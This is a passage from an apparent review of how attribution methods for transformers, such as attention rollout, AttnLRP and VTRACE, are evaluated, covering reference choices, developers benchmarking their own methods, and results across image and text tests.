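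### Gradients and known answers as references

Comparing an attribution with gradients avoids strange inputs, but gradients are also an approximation. Modarressi and colleagues object that blanking out one word at a time fails to detect words that can stand in for each other, and the same objection applies to gradients. If "great" and "amusing" are each enough to make the classifier certain that a review is positive, a small change in either word makes almost no difference, so both gradients are close to zero. Blanking out either word alone also has little effect, so both methods give the two words low scores, even though removing them together would reverse the answer. A rollout map that gave both words high scores would be correct, despite differing from both references. Abnar and Zuidema used these two references in their original correlations.

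A better reference would be a case where the answer is known. The grammatical tests by Mohebbi and colleagues and by Arras and colleagues come close, since a single word determines the correct verb form. But grammar only establishes which word should matter, and a model may reach the right answer in another way. The outlines in MVTec have the same limitation. *Tracing the Evidence* uses removal tests because written reasoning about an image has no labels for the tokens that support the response.

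Inserting known evidence into the texts would remove more of this uncertainty. One could train a classifier on texts whose labels depend only on an inserted marker, confirm that changing the marker reverses the prediction, and count how often rollout ranks the marker first. Even a good result would not show whether rollout works for ordinary evidence, which is usually spread over several words.

### Methods tested by their own developers

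New attribution methods usually score best in the comparisons in which their developers introduce them. VTRACE has the best scores on all six benchmarks with its main model, SkipPLUS scores best in most of the tests by Mehri and colleagues, and Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness under the measure that Huang and Chan designed. These methods may really be better, but their developers also chose the models, the rival methods' settings and the form of the test.

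Zhao and Shan proposed ReAGent in 2024, together with the tests that Huang and Chan later corrected. Under the corrected test, ReAGent had the lowest average sufficiency of any method except random scores, in both models. However, Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save computation, so this comparison may be unfair to it.

A method can also use information close to what the removal test measures. To balance image and text scores, VTRACE masks each kind of input and measures how much less likely the response becomes. Removing this step only lowers its insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.602, and the image-only ranking does not change. VTRACE's lead depends much more on adding up indirect paths through the generated text. The score falls to 0.470 without them.

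Jia and colleagues were not promoting a new attribution method, but they had predicted that rollout would do well on ViT-Tiny because it is computed from the attention weights that the model uses. Their controls make the wafer result more convincing than the prediction alone would. They also report the blurred test and the photographs, though both count against generalizing the wafer result.

### Patterns that hold across the tests

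Comparisons between two baselines are less open to these doubts, because neither method is the researchers' own. In the vision-language tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, AttnLRP has a better deletion score than rollout on all six benchmarks, both with the image alone and with text included. The insertion scores are less clear, since each method scores better on three benchmarks when only the image changes. AttnLRP also beat rollout in the tests by You and colleagues, who were criticizing AttnLRP. Together with the earlier results for Chefer and colleagues' gradient methods and for ALTI, these results make it fairly safe to say that rollout is not the best choice for finding the tokens whose removal changes the output.

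Combining the layers seems to help in image transformers. Full rollout beat last-layer attention on the wafers, on the product photographs and in Chefer and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which used different models and images. Text classifiers did not show the same advantage in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's comparison, where raw attention did better than rollout on four of five datasets.

Rollout has succeeded most clearly on images and done worst on text. It did worse than random on Llama 2, and it ranked lower when the vision-language tests included the question. The causal mask cannot fully explain this, because rollout also had the worst comprehensiveness of eight methods in Ferrando and colleagues' tests on encoders, which have no such mask. Image tests may be easier because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, so a test that follows a slightly misplaced map can still remove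 the right evidence.

A map's overlap with the relevant object is a poor substitute for any of these tests. On both the product photographs and the foot ulcers, the method whose maps matched the object better did worse in the faithfulness tests.
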